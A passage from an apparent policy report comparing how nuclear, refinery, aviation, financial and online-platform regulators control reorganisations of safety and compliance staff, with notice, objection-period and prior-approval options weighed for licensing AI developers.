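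The exemption for generic charts widens the gap. Suppose a company's description includes a chart showing a separate audit group with its own manager. The company may replace the chart with a paragraph stating that independent staff perform audits and report to senior management. If it later abolishes the group, it need not change the paragraph, so there is no old and new text to compare. Both steps can be legitimate, and the NRC may never receive a filing about either.

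The expected savings were small. The institute's survey found that complying with the rule cost $3,000 to $45,000 per reactor per year, or $330,000 to $4.9 million for the industry. The range was wide partly because companies could not separate this work from other costs. The NRC had received 45 requests to reduce commitments in one year, from an industry of about 110 reactors. Travers estimated that the exemptions would cover 10% to 25% of changes, and for one calculation assumed that they would eliminate eight of the 45 requests.

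On that assumption, companies would still have filed about 37 requests a year. If the industry's figure of $1 million was right and all of it was spent on the 45 requests, each request cost about $22,000. A frontier AI developer would hardly notice that amount, even adjusted for inflation, but it might well object to waiting 60 days.

The NRC planned a second, wider reform, which its staff expected to finish within about two years. Companies that chose it could have changed anything in their programmes without approval, as long as they still met appendix B and tracked whether the programmes were working. The NRC has apparently never adopted the reform, since its 2026 rules for new reactors contain the same test and the same six exemptions.

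### Two reorganisations under the rule

The NRC explained in 1999 that a company may revise job titles without approval if the post's function and its place in the organisation do not change. For example, a company's accepted description might name a Quality Assurance Department, led by a manager who reports to the site's vice-president. If the company renames the department Nuclear Oversight and calls its manager the director of oversight, but keeps the same duties, powers and reporting line, it can make the change immediately and mention it in its next periodic update.

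The company should still compare the whole text, not only the names. If the person drafting the new pages also deletes the sentence that lets the manager stop unsafe work, the company has reduced a commitment and must file, even if everyone involved thinks of the change as a renaming.

If the company moved the same manager under the head of production, it would struggle to show that its quality staff still had sufficient independence from cost and schedule. The head of production has to keep the reactor running and finish repairs on time, and would now control the budget and pay of someone whose job is sometimes to delay both. The exemption would therefore probably not apply, and the company would have to file the change with the NRC before making it. If it files on 1 March and the NRC does not reply, it may make the move on 30 April.

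The company could try to qualify for the exemption by adding protections, such as letting the manager take problems straight to the chief executive and putting someone outside production in charge of the manager's pay and budget. It could then conclude in good faith that the manager was still independent enough and that it did not need to ask for approval.

The NRC would learn of that conclusion from the periodic update, unless an inspector found it first. If the agency disagreed, it could cite the company for breaching a licence condition, but by then the manager might have worked under the head of production for a year or more. Under this rule the company always makes the first judgement, which heavily influences the outcome in such borderline cases.

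### Part 53

The NRC has also written the test into Part 53, an optional licensing route meant mainly for new kinds of reactor. The NRC (2026) announced the rule on 25 March 2026, and American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026) gives its effective date as 29 April.

Section 53.1565, *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), repeats the 1999 rule almost word for word for plants in operation, including the 60 days. The NRC could have chosen a different test for a new framework, but it kept the one its staff had criticised in 1998. This may mean the exemptions solved most of the problem, or only that nobody wanted to reopen the argument.

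The version for plants under construction has the same test and deadline but none of the six exemptions. Companies must also report within 90 days any changes that do not reduce commitments, much sooner than operating plants must. The rules may differ only because the industry deliberately left the construction rule out of its 1995 petition. A company building a plant could still have to argue about whether a new organisation chart reduces its commitments.

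For emergency plans, section 53.1565 bases the need for approval on what the company can do. A company may change its plan without approval only if it has done an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness. The eCFR text defines a reduction in effectiveness as a change that reduces the company's capability to perform an emergency planning function. The company must keep the analysis and send the NRC a summary of it within 30 days of making the change. If the change would reduce effectiveness, the company must apply to amend its licence, and the section does not treat silence from the NRC as acceptance.

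The two tests can lead to different results for the same staff cut. Suppose a company has 12 people trained to measure radiation in towns near its plant after an accident, and wants to revise its plan so that six do the job. If the old plan never stated a number, the company has not reduced an express commitment. But under the capability test, it must show that six people can take the measurements in time.

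A test of whether a change reduces effectiveness is better at catching lost capacity than a test of whether it reduces commitments, though the NRC had a reasonable objection to using the effectiveness test for quality assurance. Plants can test an emergency team in a drill, but it is hard to tell whether an audit department has become less effective. Companies and the regulator might have ended up arguing about effectiveness instead of commitments.

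### The 2026 revisions

The NRC is rewriting most of its regulations under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counts 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, and questions whether the agency has properly assessed their combined effect on safety. Two of the proposals could affect the rule on quality assurance commitments, but neither appears to replace its test.

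The NRC (2026) announced the larger proposal on 1 July. Its full text, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add an appendix T as an optional alternative to appendix B. Only applicants planning to build further copies of a reactor already built and operated could use appendix T. They would still have to send the NRC a description of their quality system for approval, including its organisational structure and levels of authority. They would also need a process for assigning enough resources to the work, and the people who independently assess the programme would need sufficient freedom from their own management.

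The proposal also lists "conforming changes" to sections 50.54 and 53.1565, which contain the test. Such changes normally adjust cross-references, and these would presumably mention appendix T alongside appendix B. The proposal's summary of major provisions does not mention a new threshold for reducing quality commitments. NukeWorker's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* reports that the NRC expected to issue the final rule in December 2026, so anyone borrowing the wording should check it against the final text.

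The same proposal would let companies use calculated measures of risk, such as the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, to show that a physical change does not need approval. The NRC does not propose an equivalent calculation for organisational changes, so the difficulty that led it to reject the industry's test in 1999 seems to remain.

The second proposal came in September and would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists reducing routine reporting and recordkeeping among the proposal's aims. If the final version made the periodic updates less frequent or less detailed, the test would stay the same, but the NRC would learn even later about reorganisations that companies had judged exempt.

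The agency's workload could also weaken the rule without any change to its text. An agency revising dozens of regulations at once has fewer people free to read a filing about a quality manager's new reporting line. If they do not get to it within 60 days, the company may make the change.

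## The British nuclear licence condition on organisational change

Every nuclear site licence in Britain contains Licence Condition 36, "Organisational capability", which requires the licence holder to keep enough people and money to run the site safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issues the licences and enforces the condition. The condition dates from about 2000, soon after inspectors found that British Energy had cut some areas too far.

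### What the condition requires

ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out the condition in six paragraphs, and ONR's *LC 36*, an inspection guide of April 2026, has the same text. In plainer words:

1. The company must provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources to operate the site safely.
2. It must make and implement adequate arrangements to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety.
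3. It must submit for approval whichever parts of those arrangements ONR specifies.
4. It may not alter the approved parts unless ONR approves the alteration.
5. The arrangements must classify changes by their safety significance, require documents that justify the safety of each change, and provide for sending those documents to ONR where appropriate.
6. If ONR directs the company to halt a change, the company must do so, and may not restart it without ONR's consent.

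A company can breach paragraph 1 without deciding to change anything. If its safety engineers resign one by one and it does not replace them, it eventually has too few, and ONR can act even though there was no reorganisation to approve. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff in this way. However, the condition does not define "adequate".

The "arrangements" in the other paragraphs are the company's management of change procedure. None of the six paragraphs requires the company to get approval for a particular change before starting it. ONR can approve the procedure and can stop a change, but its right to agree to the biggest changes in advance comes from the company's procedure, where ONR expects the company to include it. ONR calls this a derived power, and its guide for inspectors, *Organisational change* (2024), acknowledges that such powers have no formal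 legal basis.

This is less of a weakness than it sounds, because a company that skipped the agreement step would breach paragraph 2, which requires it to implement its own arrangements, and ONR could order a halt under paragraph 6. If ONR had approved that part of the procedure, the company could not delete it without ONR's permission. ONR expects to halt changes only rarely.

The condition applies to the whole company, including its headquarters and its board. ONR warns inspectors that moving an office can drive away key experts, as may have happened when Esso moved its engineers away from Longford. It also gives the example of a head of safety losing a seat on the board or executive, which leaves the directors without independent advice on safety.

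### The nuclear baseline

A company keeps a nuclear baseline, the British name for an organisational baseline, to show that its resources are adequate. Condition 36 does not mention a baseline, so the details come from ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) and the industry's own guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025). The forum brings together safety directors from nuclear companies, and ONR helped write its guide.

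A company derives its baseline from its licensed activities. If it stores used fuel, for example, somebody must keep the fuel cool, maintain the pumps, write the documents that justify the plant's safety, supervise contractors and respond to emergencies. Other people must check this work and challenge bad decisions. Each of these tasks is a role, and the company assigns one or more roles to each post on its organisation chart. It then records the skills each post requires.

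The baseline covers anyone, whatever their rank, who could harm nuclear safety, now or later, by doing something or failing to do it. It would therefore include a control room operator and the directors who oversee safety, but not the canteen staff. One person may hold several roles, but ONR does not want anyone to carry out an activity and also oversee it.

The number of people a team needs depends on its workload and on how much of their time is available. Suppose the safety documents at a site would take six engineers who were never absent. If each engineer is available only 75% of the time because of leave, sickness and training, the company needs eight. If two of the eight also spend half their available time on commercial projects, the team supplies the work of only 5.25 engineers, which is too little even though every post is filled.

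Companies often cannot calculate the workload this exactly. ONR considers it impracticable to analyse every task in detail and puts more weight on indicators such as maintenance backlogs, excessive hours and the quality of the work. A new company can start from the staffing of similar sites. Baseline numbers are therefore partly a matter of judgement, but ONR wants evidence for them and does not let a company assume that its present structure is right.

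The baseline must also describe more than the minimum. A plant may need only a few people to shut down safely and stay shut down, but many more to run normally, cope with foreseeable problems and get through a reorganisation. The Safety Directors Forum wants the baseline to show a "fully capable organisation". If an AI developer's baseline covered only the staff needed to withdraw a dangerous model, it could look complete even if the developer had too few people to test the next one.

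A company may hire contractors, but it must keep enough expertise of its own to specify their work, supervise it and judge the result. The industry calls this being an intelligent customer. The baseline should include contractors who fill permanent roles and employees who oversee contractors on one-off projects. This requirement addresses the kind of failure that damaged the fuel at Paks.

### Vacancies and single experts

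The company compares the people it needs with the people it has. If there is a gap, it must have a temporary measure and a credible plan to close the gap. It can recruit, move staff from elsewhere, bring in contractors or postpone some of the work. An AI developer with too few testers could similarly delay a release.

The allowance for leave and sickness covers short absences. If someone will be away for more than four weeks, ONR expects a formal risk assessment. Replacing one qualified employee with another does not normally need the management of change procedure, but replacing an employee with a contractor does.

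A company can fill every post and still depend on one person's knowledge. If only one engineer understands an old cooling system, the company will lose that knowledge when the engineer retires. The industry calls such people singletons. The Safety Directors Forum suggests listing them with any trained successors, and marking in red anyone the company has no plan to replace. The usual remedy is to train someone else. Some companies also record interviews with departing experts, though the forum admits that a short notice period may not leave enough time. At Tokaimura, the crew had lost its most experienced worker. A count of vacancies would have shown one missing person, while a list of singletons might have prompted the company to train a replacement.

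Companies should review the whole baseline at least once a year, even if they have made few changes. Some also have each department check its part every quarter. A gap that stays open for several quarters may mean the department has a problem, or that the company set the baseline number of people too high.

### How companies grade a change

Companies usually sort changes into four categories. They grade each change by the harm it could do if planned or carried out badly, ignoring any precautions they intend to take. Otherwise a company could give a large staff cut a low grade because of an impressive training plan, and the plan would then avoid serious scrutiny. A borderline change goes into the higher category. A change is assumed to be able to affect safety unless the company shows that it cannot.

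The definitions, examples and powers in the table come from ONR's guide on organisational change. The last column follows the forum's example of who approves each kind of change inside the company.

| Category | Possible harm if done badly | Examples | ONR's part | Approval inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major loss of safety, with possible effects beyond the site | Sale of the company; large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of a function significant to safety | Must agree before the change | Director, board member or committee chair |
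| 2 | Significant loss of safety across much or all of a site | Significant cut to a team with a safety role; change to a whole department | Gets at least 20 working days' notice and may insist on agreeing | Director of the function or committee chair |
| 3 | Minor loss of safety in one plant or department | Small cut to a team; transfer of responsibilities between departments | Can inspect the company's register and insist on agreeing | Sponsor of the change or committee chair |
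| 4 | Little or none | Cut to a team with little or no safety role | Same as category 3 | Line manager or head of function |

Category 1 is therefore a form of prior approval, and category 2 is close to an objection period. Companies do not have to notify ONR of changes in the two lower categories.

ONR's examples for its categories overlap. Those for category 1 include changes that involve more than one business unit, and those for category 3 include a transfer of responsibilities between units. Merging a testing team into another division would fit both. The examples are only illustrations, and the category is supposed to depend on the possible harm. But two reasonable managers could still grade the merger differently, and the one who chose category 3 would not have to tell ONR about it.

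### One change from proposal to review

Suppose a nuclear company employs 40 engineers to write and check its safety documents. It wants to cut the team to 24 and have it report to the director of engineering.

A senior manager sponsors the proposal and explains what problem it should solve. The Safety Directors Forum advises companies to compare several options, including some that involve no reorganisation, because managers sometimes settle on a solution before they have defined the problem. The company enters the proposal in its register of changes. Because the proposal involves redundancies, ONR expects the company to tell it before beginning the legally required consultation with staff.

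The cut significantly reduces a team with a safety role, so it belongs in at least category 2. If mistakes by this team could endanger people outside the site, category 1 would be better. Suppose the company picks category 2 and a qualified person not involved in the change confirms it.

The company then assesses the risks against the baseline. It has to work out who will take over the work of the 16 departing engineers, whether any of them is the only expert in their area, and whether the director of engineering will have reason to hurry the checks. ONR wants companies to consult the affected staff, because they may be the only people who know what their jobs involve. For complicated changes, some companies borrow a method from plant design, in which representatives of each affected group work through a list of possible failures under an independent chair. The company writes down a precaution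 for each risk, such as training two more engineers on the old cooling system.

People with no stake in the proposal then challenge it. The company may have a committee for organisational changes, and it may also consult its nuclear safety committee, which another licence condition requires. According to ONR's handbook, the nuclear safety committee must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the company's operations, and an independent member must attend each meeting. The committee can only advise, but the company must send ONR a full record within 14 days of each meeting and must tell ONR why if it intends to reject the committee's advice. ONR can therefore learn of disagreements that the company's managers might have preferred not to disclose.

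If the company submits the proposal on Monday 1 February 2027, the 20 working days end in time for it to start the cut on Monday 1 March. If ONR writes within those 20 days that it wants to review the cut, the company must wait until ONR agrees, and the guide sets no deadline for that review. If ONR does not want to review the cut, it should record its reasons and tell the company in writing, so that the company can start early.

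The company can make the cut in stages. It might let six engineers go in March and set a hold point to check that their successors have finished training and that overtime and overdue work have not risen. Only then would it let the other ten go. It could also have the new team work alongside the old one for a while, to test the new structure before relying on it.

After the last departures, the company updates the baseline to 24. Companies that hold a later review usually do so within six months of completing the change, and ask staff how their workload and duties have changed. If the company finds that the cut was a mistake, it can in principle reverse it. But by then 16 experienced engineers may have found other jobs, so the hold point in the middle probably protects the site better than the review at the end.

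### How small changes add up

The same company could cut the team four people at a time, from 40 to 36, 32, 28 and finally 24. Each cut might be small enough to pass as category 3, and ONR would receive no notice of them. The industry calls this salami slicing, and ONR expects companies' procedures to prevent it.

If the company has planned all four cuts, it should write an overarching proposal that describes the final structure, the order of the cuts and their combined risk. This proposal does not authorise any of the cuts. Each cut still needs its own proposal and a grade that takes the combined risk into account. If the company grades the overarching proposal as category 2 and one of the cuts as category 3, it has to justify the difference.

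Small changes can also accumulate without a plan, as when four managers each save a few posts in different years. The company must therefore review its register periodically and consider the total effect. Some companies give their nuclear safety committee a summary of all changes every quarter, six months or year. Inspectors also search the register for linked changes that should have had a higher grade. The baseline helps because someone has to justify every reduction of the required number below 40. Neither guide gives a formula for adding up risks, so the result depends on whether anyone studies the register carefully.

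The total amount of change matters even when the changes affect different teams. The Safety Directors Forum warns that constant reorganisation tires staff and can harm safety, and it suggests considering this when deciding whether and when to start another change. If OpenAI had followed this advice in 2026, it would have considered its earlier reorganisations before each new one.

### What inspectors have found

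ONR first examines a company's procedure when the company applies for a licence. ONR's *NNB GenCo Licence Condition 36* (2012) describes this examination for the builder of the Hinkley Point C power station. Inspectors met the company regularly over three years, and in December 2011 they questioned a sample of staff about their safety roles. They judged the arrangements adequate to support a licence, though the company was still developing them and had only begun to use them. Under its current guidance, ONR looks for about 12 months of demonstrated use before the licensing decision, because a well-written procedure may still fail when a manager is in a hurry.

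In November 2023 ONR inspected Spent Fuel Services, the division that handles used reactor fuel at the established Sellafield site (ONR 2023). The inspectors checked whether the division and its supporting departments were properly following Sellafield's company-wide arrangements for Condition 36. They gave an amber rating, the middle of three, which means that ONR seeks improvement. ONR tells its inspectors to consider enforcement whenever they propose an amber or red rating, but the rating itself is neither a penalty nor an order to halt a change. A regulator that read only the company's written procedure could easily have missed the problem, because the inspection concerned how one division applied the arrangements.

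### Weaknesses in practice

The most serious known weakness is that companies sometimes reorganise first and do the assessment afterwards. The Safety Directors Forum admits that there are "still many retrospective" assessments, although the industry has worked under the condition for more than two decades. It blames senior managers who do not understand the procedure or their part in it. More junior staff would find this hard to fix, because the people most likely to skip the procedure are those with the most power to reorganise. Several companies have responded with training for different levels of staff, and the forum suggests counting the late assessments. The board could at least see from a rising count that managers were ignoring the rules.

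The forum accepts that a company may be unable to assess a departure in advance if the person has a short notice period. This problem would matter a great deal at AI developers. If OpenAI wanted to keep its Superalignment team going after both leaders left, a baseline with named successors would have helped.

Companies also have a reason to grade changes too low, since a category 3 change needs fewer approvals and no notice. The independent check of each grade should limit this, but the checker usually works for the same company. ONR's inspectors sample the register and can question a grade, but the change may already have taken place by then.

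The forum's guide runs to 81 pages, and following all of it for every small change would leave a company little time for other work. The forum warns that companies which treat compliance as an addition to their normal work encourage a safety culture concerned with appearances. It recommends approving minor changes quickly, without a committee, and ONR accepts a simpler procedure at low-hazard sites. An AI developer that reorganises several times a year would need a quick procedure for minor changes even more than a power station does.

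It is also hard to tell how much safer the condition has made British sites. The forum justifies the procedure by citing accidents such as Longford, Texas City and Columbia, but this evidence has the selection bias described earlier. The main argument for the condition is therefore that its requirements target the known ways reorganisations do damage, especially through the loss of knowledge.

### How the British and US rules differ

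The British condition regulates a company's procedure and capability, while the US rule on quality assurance regulates the commitments in a document. An American company might cut its quality staff from 40 to 24 without approval, under the exemption for reorganisations, whereas a British company would have to classify a similar cut to a safety team as category 2 or higher. But an American company needs approval to delete a single promised audit, which in Britain might never reach the regulator as an organisational change. The US test is easier to apply, because both sides can compare the old text with the new. The British test depends on possible harm, which the NRC rejected as a trigger for quality programmes. ONR asks for a reasoned judgement that someone independent has checked, rather than a calculation. In the United States, a reduction in commitment can go ahead if the regulator hasn't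 replied after 60 days. In Britain, a category 2 change can go ahead after 20 working days without a reply, but a category 1 change has to wait until ONR agrees.

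## Staffing and management changes in refineries, aviation and finance

Outside nuclear power, regulators' control over reorganisations varies widely. A Californian refinery assesses its own staff cuts. A British bank must tell its regulator about a large restructuring, while a European airline needs approval before it changes who is accountable for safety. In the European Union, the largest online platforms cannot dismiss their head of compliance without the approval of their own board.

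### Refineries

California wrote a separate safety rule for refineries, section 5189.1 of Title 8 of its regulations, after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Subsection (t) requires a company to assess four kinds of change before making them:

- a reduction in staffing;
- a reduction in employees' classification, meaning their job grade;
- a change in the length of shifts;
- an increase in employees' responsibilities.

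The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* limits this duty to changes that last more than 90 calendar days and affect operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. The duty therefore covers changes to a refinery's safety staff, including contractors in permanent positions.

The rule also sets a threshold of 15%, but its scope is unclear. The words "at or above 15%" come at the end of the list, so they may qualify all four kinds of change or only the increase in responsibilities. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, prepared for a 2016 hearing, lists the same changes without a percentage, so the state probably added the number later. The Washington State Legislature's refinery rule, *Management of organizational change*, has the same thresholds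 and the same ambiguity.

The reading matters when a company cuts staff in stages. Suppose a refinery reduces a team of 40 safety engineers to 35, then 31, 27 and finally 24. If the 15% applies only to responsibilities, the company must assess every step, because each one reduces staffing. If it also applies to staffing, the staff cuts require no assessment, because the largest step removes just under 13% of the team. The extra work might not trigger an assessment either, because each remaining engineer's share of an unchanged workload rises by less than 15% at every step. Subsection (t) sets no period over which a company must add up its cuts, so under this second reading the team could lose 40% of its staff without an assessment.

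A company can also shrink a team without announcing a cut by leaving posts vacant. Guidance from Contra Costa Health, the health agency of a Californian county with oil refineries, covers reductions in the number of positions and the number of people filling them, so a company that leaves a post empty may still need an assessment.

Before the assessment, the company must check that the job descriptions for all affected posts are accurate, so that it can measure added duties against them. A team then records the proposed change, the team's members, what it considered, and its findings and recommendations. It must also analyse human factors, such as task difficulty, the time tasks take, and employees' experience and fatigue. The refinery manager or a delegate certifies that the assessment is accurate and that the change meets the requirements of subsection (t). The company must tell the affected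 employees before making the change.

Workers and their representatives must be able to take part at every stage, and a union may choose which employees join the team. They can see all the documents the company produces under the rule, including trade secrets, although the company may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. One reason for involving them, according to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, is that operators may be the only people who know certain things about a plant. The Board also warned that a staff cut might make no difference on an ordinary day but weaken the response to an emergency.

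The company still makes the decision. Subsection (t) does not require it to send the assessment to Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, although the agency can ask for the document without opening a formal inspection. The company may not have to follow the team's advice either. For most other safety reviews under section 5189.1, it can reject a recommendation only for listed reasons, such as a factual error, and must justify the rejection in writing. It cannot call a recommendation infeasible because of cost alone. The list of reviews covered by these limits omits assessments of organisational change, so a manager could apparently certify that a report opposing a staff cut was accurate and then make the cut.

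The four triggers also miss some losses of independence. If a refinery moved its safety engineers under the production manager without changing their numbers, grades, shifts or duties, none of the triggers would clearly apply. By contrast, the US nuclear rule's exemption for reorganisations protects independence but not staff numbers.

Cal/OSHA can cite and fine a company that breaks the rule. Insurance Journal's *California Employers Cited $1.75M in Refinery Worker Death* (2022) reports that the agency cited Valero's Benicia refinery and three contractors for a combined $1.75 million after a worker suffocated in a confined space. A company that skipped an assessment would probably pay much less if nobody had been hurt.

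Refiners have fought hardest over employee participation. Their trade association sued the state over section 5189.1, and state officials agreed in a settlement to amend it. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025) left subsection (t) unchanged but would have required workers' representatives to be employees at the site. It would also have let a company satisfy the duty of "effective participation" by giving advance notice and considering what participants said.

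The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board listed the amendments on its *Agenda* (2026) for 17 September and unanimously rejected them. Gruenberg (2026), in *Steelworkers, Bluegreen Alliance beat oil giant ‘safety’ plans*, describes the settlement as barring union representatives and other workers from safety reviews. This overstates the change, because a union could still have selected an employee at the site. But an employee whose job depends on the refinery may find it harder to oppose a staff cut than an outside union official. The agenda also listed two of the association's lawsuits as pending, so the dispute may not be over.

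### Aviation

A European airline needs an air operator certificate (AOC), which works much like a licence. Under a rule called ORO.GEN.130, it must get approval before it changes certain parts of its organisation. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder* contains the British text.

The rule covers changes to the scope of the certificate and to the operations specifications, the detailed terms on which the airline may fly. It also covers changes to two parts of the management system, namely the airline's safety policy and its lines of responsibility and accountability, including a senior executive's direct accountability for safety.

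An airline whose safety manager reports to the chief executive would need approval to put the manager under the head of flight operations, because that changes a line of accountability. It probably wouldn't need approval under this part of the rule to cut the manager's staff from ten to six without changing any reporting lines.

Under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*, airlines should apply at least 30 days before a change to their air operator certificate. They should give 20 days' notice of a planned change of safety manager or of certain other named managers. If a manager resigns unexpectedly, the airline should tell the CAA as early as it can. An airline that has heard nothing after the 30 days must keep waiting and cannot treat the silence as approval.

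The CAA's *ARO.GEN.330 Changes* requires the regulator to approve a change once it is satisfied that the airline meets the applicable requirements. An airline whose safety organisation exceeds those requirements could therefore probably get approval to reduce it to the minimum. The regulator also sets the conditions under which the airline may operate during the change. For example, it might let an airline reorganise its safety department but bar it from adding new aircraft types until the new managers have settled in.

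The sanction is unusually firm because the CAA must suspend, limit or revoke the certificate of an airline that makes a change without the approval it needs. It may also take other enforcement measures. A limit could be mild, but the CAA cannot send only a warning letter. An airline loses money every day it cannot fly, so even a short suspension would cost far more than waiting for a decision.

Airlines make less important changes under a procedure that the regulator has approved, and must still report them. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, explains that the regulator and the airline can agree on the scope of these changes when the airline first gets its certificate. This lets them settle many disagreements about what needs approval before a particular reorganisation is proposed. The CAA's *GM1 ORO.GEN.130(b) Changes related to an AOC holder* lists the procedure for notifying changes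 among the items that need approval, so an airline can't shorten the list of changes it reports without the regulator's approval.

### Finance

British financial firms mostly have to notify their regulators of a reorganisation rather than seek approval. Principle 11, one of the basic rules for these firms, requires them to be open and cooperative with their regulators and, in the wording published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), to disclose anything of which the regulator would reasonably expect notice. Current guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies this to any proposed restructuring or reorganisation that could significantly affect a firm's "risk profile or resources".

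This trigger has no percentage, so each firm has to judge what is significant. A large bank that cut 16 of its 500 compliance staff might reasonably decide that it need not notify the FCA, but a broker that cut one of its two compliance officers would have a much weaker case. The guidance sets no notice period either, although the FCA expects firms to raise such plans early, before they commit to them. The FCA cannot refuse a plan under Principle 11. If it objects to one, it has to persuade the firm or use another power, such as restricting the business the firm may do.

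A firm that doesn't notify the regulator takes a risk, because a breach of Principle 11 can lead to disciplinary action, according to a 2014 version of the PRA's *SUP Supervision manual*. But the FCA would first have to show that it could reasonably have expected notice, which is harder than showing that a firm missed a numerical threshold.

Whether or not it has reorganised, a firm must also tell the FCA immediately if it may fail to meet the threshold conditions, the minimum standards for keeping its permission to operate. These standards require adequate resources, including staff. If a bank's compliance officers resigned one by one until it could no longer do the work properly, the bank would have to report this even though no manager had decided to shrink the team.

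Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm needs the regulator's approval before someone takes a specified senior post, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or head of compliance. The regulator considers whether the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound. In 2025 the law gave it three months to decide. Firms may use a deputy without approval to cover an unexpected absence for a limited time, which was long set at 12 weeks. An AI developer whose head of safety resigned without warning would need a similar allowance.

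The regulator approves the person who runs a team but not changes to the team itself. Suppose a bank's head of compliance has 40 staff. The bank can cut the staff to 24 without approval, though it must give notice if the effect could be significant. It can also dismiss the head without approval, but it must report the departure and get approval for a permanent successor.

The regime still gives the team some indirect protection. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which the firm must revise and send to the regulator when those responsibilities change significantly, so the regulator would learn if the bank moved compliance under another executive. The regulator can also take action against a senior manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A head of compliance who may have to answer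 for missed checks therefore has good reason to object in writing to a damaging staff cut.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act controls the removal of a company's head of compliance, rather than the appointment. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 41 requires each of these companies to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority and resources. The head of the function reports directly to the management body, usually the board, and the company may not remove the head without that body's prior approval.

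A chief executive therefore can't dismiss an inconvenient head of compliance alone. The directors have to make the decision and can later be held to account for it, and the head has a chance to explain the dispute to them. But if most directors side with the chief executive, they can approve the dismissal without any regulator's agreement. The company must give the European Commission and a national regulator the name of the head of compliance, so they should at least learn that somebody new has the job.

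Article 41 does not require the board's approval for cuts to compliance staff other than the head. A company that removed most of them might still breach its duty to provide enough resources, for which the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. As with Britain's nuclear condition, how many people are enough is open to argument.

### Why the controls differ

In 2013, Parliament's Commission on Banking Standards wanted stronger personal accountability in British banking because senior bankers had avoided responsibility for failures by pointing to collective decisions or claiming ignorance. This helps explain why regulators approve named people. The reasons for most of the other choices have to be inferred from the industries themselves.

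The number of companies a regulator oversees seems to explain surprisingly little about whether it approves reorganisations itself. The FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms, many of which reorganise often, so it could hardly approve every restructuring. But California had only 12 refineries in 2016, few enough for officials to review every large staff cut, and it still had refineries assess the cuts themselves. The EU's strictest rules for platforms cover only a few dozen services, yet the EU also left the removal of compliance heads to company boards.

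The legal form of supervision may better explain the difference between refineries and airlines. An airline's certificate depends on a management system that the regulator has already examined, so changes to that system go back to the regulator. Cal/OSHA enforces workplace safety rules but does not license refineries, so it has no certificate to amend.

The kind of change probably matters too. Airlines use fairly stable technology and have similar management structures, so an official can compare a proposed reporting line with many others. Lines of accountability also change less often than staff numbers. The right number of operators for an old refinery unit depends more on the plant, and the people who work there may judge it better than an official could.

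Control may be lighter in finance partly because staffing changes and their effects are easier to reverse. Poor compliance often does its damage over months, which gives a regulator time to make the firm hire more people, and money can repair many of the losses. Ease of reversal does not explain the rule for airlines, which can restore an old reporting line in a day. The possible harm is probably more important for airlines, since nobody can reverse a crash. For online platforms, lawmakers may also have been wary of giving officials a veto over managers whose work affects what people can publish.

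The table runs from internal assessment to a regulator's approval, with the nuclear rules included for comparison.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | Who decides | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian refineries | Lower staffing or grades, different shift lengths, or more duties, for over 90 days; 15% threshold of unclear scope | Assessment before the change | The company, with employee participation | Citation and fine |
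| EU Digital Services Act | Removal of the head of compliance | Approval before removal | The company's management body | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| British finance: restructurings | Possible significant effect on risk profile or resources | Notice while the change is still a proposal | The company, unless the regulator uses another power | Disciplinary action |
| US nuclear quality assurance | Reduction in commitment | Company may proceed after 60 days without a reply | The NRC, if it replies in time | Enforcement of the licence |
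| British finance: senior managers | Appointment to a specified senior post | Approval before the person takes the post | The FCA or PRA | Disciplinary action |
| European airlines | Change to lines of accountability or safety policy | Application at least 30 days before, under British guidance; no change until approval | The aviation regulator | Suspension, limitation or loss of the certificate |
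| British nuclear sites | Change that could cause a major loss of safety | No change until the regulator agrees | ONR | Order to halt the change; enforcement of the licence |

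## Choosing between notice, an objection period and prior approval

A legislature that licenses AI developers has five main options for regulating changes to their safety teams: no special rule, publication after the change, prior notice, an objection period or prior approval. Suppose a developer wants to merge its 40-person testing team into the product-quality department on 1 March.

If there is no special rule, the merger goes ahead and the state can act only under general law, usually after something has gone wrong. California relied on general law when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

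If a developer reorganises its safety team on 1 March and has 30 days to publish the change, outsiders may not hear of it until 31 March, when the testers already have new managers. Publication can still prevent some harm, because a company may drop a plan that it would be embarrassed to explain. Prior notice lets officials ask questions in February, and an objection period or prior approval also lets them refuse the change.

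| Option | What it can prevent | What it costs | What it assumes about the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Changes that managers avoid for fear of a lawsuit | Nothing beforehand; litigation afterwards | It can prove after an accident that the company's safety work was inadequate |
| Publication afterwards | Secret changes and some embarrassing ones | A few hours of drafting | It can leave most of the pressure to staff, customers and journalists |
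| Prior notice | Changes that the company drops when officials question them | Drafting and earlier planning | It reads the notices and has another power for serious cases |
| Objection period | Harmful changes that officials recognise in time | A delay of fixed length | It has enough staff to find a bad change before the period ends |
| Prior approval | Harmful changes that officials recognise, however long they take | A delay of uncertain length | It decides promptly and is willing to refuse |

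### What others have proposed

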